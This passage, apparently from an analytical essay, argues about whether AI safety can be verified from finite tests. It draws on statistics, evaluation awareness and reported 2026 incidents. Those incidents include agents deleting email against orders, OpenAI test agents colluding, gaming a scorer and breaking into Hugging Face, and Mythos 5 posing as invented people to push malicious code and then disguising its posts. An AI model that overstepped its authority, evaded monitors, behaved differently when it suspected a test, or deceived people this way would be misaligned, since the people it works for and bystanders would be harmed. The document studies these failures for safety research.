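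### Grue and quus

The third step comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1946 and developed in 1955. In Warren's (2021) version, a thing is "grue" if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Yet everyone expects the next emerald to be green, and the puzzle is to explain why the evidence supports that prediction and not the prediction that it will be grue.

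Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue and observed, or green and unobserved. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed, bleen if not", and would think "green" was the contrived word.

Arvan also draws on a paradox about rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose a man has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. His past sums fit both rules. The sceptic then claims that no fact, even one about the man's mind, settles which rule he meant.

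That last claim matters less for AI safety. A developer needs to know what the model will output for 68 and 57, regardless of what, if anything, it means by "plus". The network's weights and any random numbers it uses determine that output before anyone runs it, but it is difficult to find out what the output will be.

### Bridges, medicines and people

If a bridge has stood for fifty years, that record fits the hypothesis that it will stay sound no better than the hypothesis that it will stay sound only until next week. The same is true of a medicine that has helped 10,000 patients, or a babysitter with excellent references. If Arvan's four steps justify distrusting AI, they seem to justify distrusting all of these too.

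Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people. He thinks AI can be "adequately aligned" only in the way humans are, through police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But relying on deterrence also means inferring future behaviour from a finite record. That record fits a model that will stop responding to threats next Tuesday as well as it fits one that will always respond. So if finite evidence can't justify trusting the model, it can't justify trusting the police to deter it either.

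He also argues that AI systems reason strategically, and that hiding a misaligned goal is often the best way to achieve it. This does distinguish AI systems from bridges, which cannot choose when to collapse. But this argument is separate from the four steps and relies on evidence about how models behave. If the four steps were sound, no one could justifiably generalise from that evidence.

### Counting hypotheses and weighing them

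Arvan's paper concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because misaligned functions so greatly outnumber aligned ones. This doesn't follow, since infinitely many possibilities can share a small probability. Suppose a developer gives a 99 per cent probability to $H$, the hypothesis that a model will always be honest. She divides the other 1 per cent among hypotheses $S_1, S_2, S_3, \dots$, where $S_k$ means that it turns dishonest in year $k$:

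$$P(H) = 0.99, \qquad P(S_k) = 0.01 \times 2^{-k}.$$

Ten years of honest behavior by the model rule out the first ten rival hypotheses. The remaining ones had a total prior probability of $0.01 \times 2^{-10}$, so the chance that the model will ever turn dishonest is now about 1 in 100,000.

Arvan is right that the evidence never changes the odds between $H$ and a rival that still fits. For example, $S_{11}$ is exactly as probable relative to $H$ after ten years as at the start. But the total probability of the rivals falls as the evidence eliminates them. Arvan's conclusion would follow from the number of functions alone only if every function had the same probability. That is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1, and infinitely many equal probabilities would add up to either 0 or infinity.

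The developer's starting probabilities matter. If she had given honesty only 1 per cent and the rivals 99, the chance that the model will ever turn dishonest would still be about 9 per cent after ten honest years. Goodman's puzzle shows that she can't justify her choice just by calling honesty the simpler hypothesis.

The way models are trained gives a reason to expect that a model that is honest in tests will stay honest, and this reason doesn't depend on the words used to describe its behaviour. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its outputs on the training data. A model that turns dishonest on a particular date needs some mechanism that tracks the date and changes its answers, and training is unlikely to build a mechanism that never improves those outputs. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that alignment requires understanding how data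 shapes a network's structure and how it generalises. It also concedes that enough understanding for safety may be out of reach.

However, "honest until I gain power" is less arbitrary than "honest until midnight". A model with a misaligned goal that can reason about its situation needs no special mechanism to behave well while it is weak. It can use the same abilities that training rewards on ordinary tasks to work out when misbehaviour would serve its goal. The objection from training therefore rules out most of Arvan's infinitely many rivals, but not "honest until I gain power", which is the one people worry about most.

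### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Arvan considers this additional finite data with the same weakness, and denies that Anthropic "mapped the mind" of a model by isolating millions of concepts in it.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have raised a similar problem. One of their tools is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a probe which detects the sentiment of a text with 95 per cent accuracy doesn't identify the one direction in the network that represents sentiment, because other directions may work equally well and the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with sentiment. Researchers need further assumptions to choose between these explanations. *Everything,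 Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines the problem in toy networks and argues that anyone who thinks it disappears in large models has to show why.

Inspecting a system's internals can still reveal differences that behavioural tests miss. Two login programs may accept and reject the same thousand test passwords, but anyone who reads the code can see that one of them also checks the date. Although neural networks are much harder to read, a safety check only has to rule out dangerous functions, not identify exactly which function the network has learned.

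### Three divided by the number of tests

Statistics gives a more precise idea of what clean tests are worth. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When a system completes $n$ tests without a failure, statisticians call $3/n$ the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

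After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 10 million times a day, the tests are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests. The hospital in the freezer example, with its limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, would need 30,000 clean simulated years.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the tests are independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each of them 100 times, and the model treats every rewording alike, she has in effect run only 100 tests. The limit is then 3 per cent, or 300,000 failures a day.

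Testers also have to notice every failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automatic monitor to catch models cheating on its tests, but warned that the monitor may miss some attempts, so its counts may be too low. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6,000 a day. The system also has to stay the same, so a new version of the model or new permissions would require new tests.

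Above all, the uses have to resemble the tests. If they don't, the failure rate in testing may be a poor estimate of the failure rate in use. The figure $3/n$ holds only if the system does in use what it did in the tests, so it is not a bound in the sense defined earlier.

Even a large number of tests can miss rare failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought its Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If such incidents occurred at random at that rate, there would be about an 80% chance of seeing none in a batch of 10,000 tests.

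However, the incidents did not occur at random, since all of them involved tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The search also missed some relevant transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, but most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's next models raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made Anthropic less certain.

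Testers can sometimes estimate the chance of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply, even if it is one in a million. The calculation is much harder for an agent that might cause the same harm through thousands of sequences of actions. It also covers only the prompts that the testers thought to try.

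### Predicting an agent in a new setting

When use differs from the tests, someone who knows an agent's goals and beliefs may still be able to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated the limits of such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people observed it. They also assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to score highest, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the observers know what the score measures.

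Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. The observers know how well each treatment worked in the original patients. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Only 40 per cent of the original patients had that blood pressure. Treatment A worked for all of that 40 per cent and B for half, so A's lead among them amounted to 20 per cent of all the original patients.

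Nobody has seen how either treatment works in the other 60 per cent of patients at the new blood pressure. The AI might expect A to succeed in all of them and B in none, or the reverse. If $\Delta$ is the success rate that it expects from A minus the rate that it expects from B, then

$$0.2 - 0.6 \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.6.$$

The AI picks A if $\Delta$ is positive and B if it is negative. Since $\Delta$ could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, the observers can't rule out either choice. If 90 per cent of the original patients had shared that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.55, so the observers would have known that the AI would pick A.

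Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range of decisions it might make. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, not how, observers can't rule out any decision, however much data they have.

Weaker assumptions give weaker predictions. If the AI's beliefs about probabilities may be off by 0.1, the lower limit in the medical example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the observers don't know how the AI's real goal relates to the score they have been recording, they can't predict anything, which is close to Arvan's position. But if they know something about the goal, they can use finite data to rule out particular decisions in untested situations. That may be enough for safety if the decisions ruled out are the harmful ones.

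### Agents that react to the test

A test may also change the behaviour that it measures. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a test can't distinguish between two possible agents that behave identically in every situation it covers, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. This is almost true by definition, and the paper doesn't claim that it makes testing useless.

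His simulation shows how much failure rates can differ between testing and use. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround a bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

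Eight failures in 100,000 independent tests give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.014 per cent on the failure rate. The second agent's failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times higher, although the arithmetic was correct. A simple rule about guardrails was enough to cause the difference, without any intention to deceive.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a more hopeful result. Let $I$ be the amount of information (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms) that an agent's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test. Let $V$ be the most by which the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and use. If tests and use are equally likely beforehand, then

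$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If nothing distinguishes a test from real use, $I$ is zero and the agent must behave the same way in both. But suppose slight clues let the agent guess correctly whether it is being tested 55 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50. Then $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ can be as large as 0.1, so something that never happens in tests might happen in a tenth of real uses. A guarantee that this figure is below 1 in 10,000 would require the agent to guess correctly less than 50.005 per cent of the time.

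To show that a language model can switch in this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described ordinary use. It gave the right label every time on new prompts. When he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of cases and no valid label in two thirds. He deliberately trained the model to switch, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. It suggests that testers can expose a crude switch by varying the wording, though a more capable model might detect a test however they phrase it.

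### Models that suspect a test

The leading models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute could tell partly because models still write out some of their reasoning.

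A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring whether behaviour changes. For its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript and a judge score the findings. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, readers can't tell from this figure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

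In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, though, recognisable tests could underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

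Models' awareness of being tested also makes improvements hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer Claude models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. As in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, both explanations fit the same test results but imply different behaviour outside the tests. To choose between them, researchers need other evidence, such as how the models behave in ordinary use when nothing suggests a test.

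### Who can foresee the harm?

Realistic tests are expensive, and the people who most need the results can rarely run their own. In many countries, courts hold people responsible for accidental harm only if they could reasonably have foreseen it. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that this principle works badly for AI. Ordinary users can't foresee what an AI system will do, because they expect anything that talks like a person to think like one. Developers could foresee much more, since they have the system, computing power and expertise, but they have little incentive to look for harm or publish what they find.

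Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had actually learned to recognise snow, because most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background. A user who saw only correct answers would have had no reason to suspect this, but a developer could have discovered it by testing the classifier on a few pictures of wolves on grass.

She proposes that courts ask what each party knew, or should have known, about the system's tendencies. Courts would start by presuming that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that it should not make decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence, including tests by independent third parties on a representative sample of real uses. A representative sample is also the main condition for the $3/n$ rule.

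The words "should have known" are essential to the proposal, because developers who were liable only for harms they knew about could reduce their liability by testing less. Anthropic's publication of its own incidents and risk ratings suggests that the incentives are not quite as bad as Rane describes, although cheema complains that the company left out the most important figure. The proposal would do more about unforeseen harms than unpredictable ones, because a developer can't be at fault for missing something that no available test would have revealed.

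## Unintended ends caused by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents deleted a researcher's email against her instructions, broke into another company's servers, and tried to get malicious code into public software. Nobody in charge of the agents wanted these results. If people could have predicted them with the knowledge they had, the results were merely unforeseen and lend little support to Premise 1. Noticing them late would support Premise 3, that nobody can rely on catching a harm in time unless they ruled it out beforehand.

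### A deleted inbox

On 23 February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting messages anyway. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

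The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have dropped her instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. When she later asked about the instruction, the agent replied that it remembered it and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

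Anyone who knew that agents condense long inputs could have predicted that a rule given once might disappear. A trial on an inbox of realistic size might well have shown it. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", which seems fair. In this report's terms, the loss was unforeseen but predictable. She noticed it while it was happening, which limited the harm. Her first attempt to interrupt the agent didn't work, perhaps because it was just another message to an agent that was already failing to follow one.

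### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

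Between 11 and 13 July, these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines. They went from controlling one worker to having deep access to several such groups in under 13 hours.

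Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

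OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to the tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code, called a flag, as proof that it had broken in. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They held back from using this method because they expected the scorer to also check how they had got the flags. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

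If METR is right, the agents attacked another company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. Someone who knew that the agents wanted a high score could have predicted that they would try to cheat, but predicting this attack would also have required knowing about their false belief. Similarly, in Bellot and colleagues' example of the medical AI, the observers knew the AI's goal but not what it expected from each treatment.

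METR's conclusion about motive is provisional. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

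### Eight weeks of warnings

There were general warnings about this kind of attack. Hugging Face said it matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", Cyber Daily reported. By late July, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The dates in OpenAI's report show that the company also had much more specific warnings from its own agents.

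| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, left notes for each other on a shared software server, then used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June–4 July | During ExploitGym, took administrator control of the server and overloaded it | An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they advised that it need not stop |
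| 5–7 July | Lost access when OpenAI took the server offline | Found the takeover, restricted access to the server and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | In separate activity, took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | Received an alert, connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack and stopped the tests |

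OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after one of its teams first saw forbidden internet access. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traced it only after an alert about a separate attack, in which agents targeted OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face might have traced the intruder eventually without that alert, because its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server.

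Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, which limited the harm. The harm was also limited because many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, when their runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once. The break-in had begun on Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its remedies a change to the company's alerts, so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

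OpenAI could also have predicted which tasks would cause trouble. The creators of ExploitGym had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. OpenAI could have used this pattern to decide which runs to watch most closely, though it doesn't predict what any one agent will do.

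Training had also strengthened the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received the full reward. When OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from its training runs, it found that cheating had become more common over the runs that produced the research model. The evidence was available before July, but OpenAI looked for it only afterwards.

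### Fake accounts and malicious code

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Four days later, agents under test at the UK's AISI began acting against outsiders too. The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

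In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the submission in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

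AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This fits Merton's remark that people expect what worked before to work again.

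A faulty prompt can explain only some of the cases in which agents went out of bounds. It led those agents to believe they could not solve the task any other way, but agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. A maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the actions affected real people and organisations.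 The two findings can both be true, since having to deal with invented people affects a maintainer even if he turns them down.

AISI was better prepared for this than almost anybody. In March it published a benchmark of whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April it reported that an OpenClaw agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. On 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Yet it had not foreseen that agents would try to deceive strangers, and it described the events of the following week as reaching "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

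### Replaying the attack

In October, AISI researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in July, that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Asking the model about the consequences was therefore a poor way to predict whether it would attack.

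Putting the model in the situation worked better. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI had reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

This is fairly strong evidence that the July behaviour was predictable, even though nobody foresaw it. A simulation much like October's could have revealed it in June. But the October researchers knew which attack to look for, and it is much easier to design a test for an attack after reading a transcript of one. Before July, somebody would have had to choose this scenario from a very large number of others.

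The replay also weakens the excuse that the model thought no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. AISI (2026) concluded that its own test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, which amounts to asking for a bound.

### Test conditions and ordinary use

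Both July incidents happened in tests with safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions customers normally get. A separate program that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked.

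These results are preliminary, and they come from the company whose product is in question. Even if they are accurate, a rate a hundred times lower gives the same number of attacks if people run a hundred times as many agents. But the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face relied heavily on each other's discoveries, so seven agents, a hundredth as many, would probably not have got nearly as far.

AISI also found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but AISI and OpenAI had transcripts to search once something looked wrong. Many people who let an agent sort their email would not know where to look. Of the three incidents, only Yue's, the least serious, happened in ordinary use.

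The Hugging Face servers were real, and so was the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. Developers routinely test models with their safeguards off, including their most capable systems, before anyone else can use them. An argument about whether people can keep AI from causing harm has to cover these tests as well as the finished product.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

A few incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents doing something their users had not authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that would exceed it. In one task, the agent may read a programming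 forum to solve a problem but may not post there from the user's account.

They gave every task to four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model worked at two levels of reasoning effort and inside three different harnesses (a harness is the software that lets a model act as an agent). This made

$$286 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 = 6{,}864$$

runs. Nothing in the software prevented the unauthorised actions, but every task could be completed without them.

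The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 per cent, for GLM 5.3. At the overall rate, five such tasks would produce about one overstep on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in five tasks is $1 - 0.808^5$, or about 66 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rates under different conditions.

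| Comparison | Rate of overstepping (%) | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3 / 19.1 | No |
| Overstep causes direct harm / no direct harm | 17.9 / 20.8 | No |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task / ordinary pressure | 17.6 / 23.5 | Yes |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0 / 21.6 | Yes |

The result for ordinary pressures, such as a vaguely worded request or something tempting just outside the task, is the most relevant to unintended harm. These pressures led agents to exceed their authority more often than planted instructions did, so keeping attackers out would leave much of the problem in place. More reasoning didn't solve it, and neither did competence. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.1 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate.

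The comparison suggests that consulting the user helps, but doesn't prove it. Agents may ask more often when a task makes the boundary obvious, and they might have behaved well on those tasks anyway. The experiment also used a language model as the user, and it reliably refused anything out of bounds. A real person who gets twenty such questions a day might start approving them without reading them.

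The finding that agents overstepped in a fifth of tasks can't be generalised to all the work people give them. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that had already led agents astray, which raises the figure, but counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, which lowers it. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for a day. Another model judged the runs, though it agreed with a human on 97 of the 100 that the human checked for overstepping.

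Even so, the overall rate varied only from 18.1 to 19.7 per cent between harnesses. The harness mattered more for individual models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14 per cent of runs in two harnesses and 18.9 per cent in the third, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured in one harness will hold in another.

A stable rate of oversteps also does not limit the harm they cause, because deleting a promotional email and deleting the only copy of a contract each count as one overstep.

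### Severe harm from harmless requests

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmless requests that lead an agent operating a computer to do something seriously unsafe. In one example, a user asks for an account with restricted access to a machine. The agent sets it up but also turns on password logins for every account, which makes the whole machine easier to attack.

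Their program, AutoElicit, searches for such requests automatically, starting with an ordinary task from a standard benchmark. A language model suggests a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and rewords the request slightly to make that harm more likely. The program then has an agent carry out the request, checks the result and revises the wording, keeping the request realistic and innocent.

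Jones and colleagues began with 361 reworded requests. Their search led Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model now several generations old, to cause harm in up to 72.5 per cent of the operating-system requests and 60.8 per cent of those that involved several applications. They counted only cases in which the agent's written reasoning showed it deliberately working towards the harmful result, and excluded simple slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save".

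These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often a typical request leads to harm. Suppose each rewording has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing harm. A search that tries 20 of them will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

although 19 out of 20 rewordings are harmless on average. A user who makes one request faces the 5 per cent risk, or much less if her wording is not one that such a search would choose.

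The study supports both sides of Premise 1. Jones and colleagues argue that no instruction in ordinary language can list every constraint the user has in mind, as in the example of the vase and the robot. A user therefore can't foresee every way an agent might misread her. But their search found hundreds of specific harms without anyone having to suffer them first, though it can't show that it found them all. Requests that caused harm with one agent also tended to do so with others, so a developer could use them to predict weaknesses in an unreleased model.

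### Could anyone have predicted the incidents?

The argument that the harm was predictable is strongest in OpenAI's case. By 27 June its staff knew that agents were using a shared server as a message board and as a route to other systems. Staff could have seen that the test was out of control without predicting that the agents would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

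Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because once an attack has happened, people can pick out the alerts that pointed to it and forget the ones that came to nothing. The leaders responsible for security at OpenAI, who had to make the decision, also did not know on 5 July what the message board meant, although other employees had seen it in use.

OpenAI's next steps are better evidence for the pessimists. On 5 and 6 July it blocked the weaknesses it had found in the server and removed the shared password from new work. By 9 July the agents had got out through a previously unknown weakness in the same server. OpenAI knew by then what kind of thing its agents would try, but it had closed only the routes they had already taken. After 20 July it removed the server from that environment, which did not require knowing what other flaws the server had.

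The warnings were also more accurate about whether something would go wrong than about how badly. None of those described here gave any reason to expect a coordinated attack by 700 agents, and AISI's surprise was also about severity. Keeping harm below a limit requires an estimate of its size, which a list of possible harms doesn't provide.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face case in September. Its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* calls the case one of the clearest real-world warnings yet that people might lose control of capable agents whose goals conflict with human intentions. It finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and notes that stopping the agents in this case does not show that people will keep control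 of more capable ones.

OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in and chose to let the test continue, so its slowness in July doesn't show that nobody could have been quicker. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer could not be relied on to notice in time, but much weaker evidence that nobody ever can.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Even a single incident can be hard to recognise when each organisation has only part of the evidence. Until Hugging Face and OpenAI compared stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face was investigating an intruder it had not publicly identified, and OpenAI had the intruder's transcripts but did not know whom the intruder had attacked.

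## Limits that hold whatever the system does

OpenAI's agents used a software server to reach the internet in May and again in July. When OpenAI removed the server, it closed every route through it, including any that nobody had found yet, without having to predict what the agents would try next. This limit is a counterexample to Premise 2, that people can bound harm in advance only if they can predict what the system will bring about.

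Suppose the hospital in the freezer example lets its agent buy bulbs and timers, using a prepaid card that the bank tops up to 500 euros each morning. In 30 days the agent can spend at most

$$30 \times 500 = 15{,}000 \text{ euros}.$$

The agent can't spend more than the balance of the hospital's account, whether it is careful, careless or trying to ruin the hospital, and however clever it is. The hospital has to predict that the bank's software will refuse a larger payment, but that software does one simple thing, and the hospital doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

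The cap limits only spending. For 40 euros the agent can buy an extension lead that overheats and starts a fire, and for 300 it can rent a server and run a second copy of itself. If the agent can also sign contracts, the cap no longer limits spending either, because a contract can commit the hospital to payments that never go through the card.

### Permissions and physical capacity

Physical capacity can limit a system in the same way as a limit on its permissions, such as a spending cap. A syringe pump loaded with 50 millilitres of a drug can't deliver 60, whatever software controls it. This protects the patient only if they would survive receiving all 50 millilitres at once. A nurse who loads less than a dangerous dose limits the harm the pump can do without knowing anything about its software.

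All such limits depend on the system being unable to bypass them. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a mathematical proof of safety that does not depend on the agent's goals. The proof requires everything the agent does to the outside world to pass through a single checked boundary, which allows only certain types of action. It doesn't cover agents that can access files or the network directly, bugs in the underlying software, or hardware faults. It also applies to a mathematical model of the program, which may differ from the running program.

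*Containment Verification* also explains how a proof can pass all its checks while the part of the system that matters for safety goes unmonitored. This can happen when a rule is true only because the model leaves out what the rule is about. For example, "the agent never pays an unapproved supplier" is easy to prove about a model of the hospital that contains no payments.

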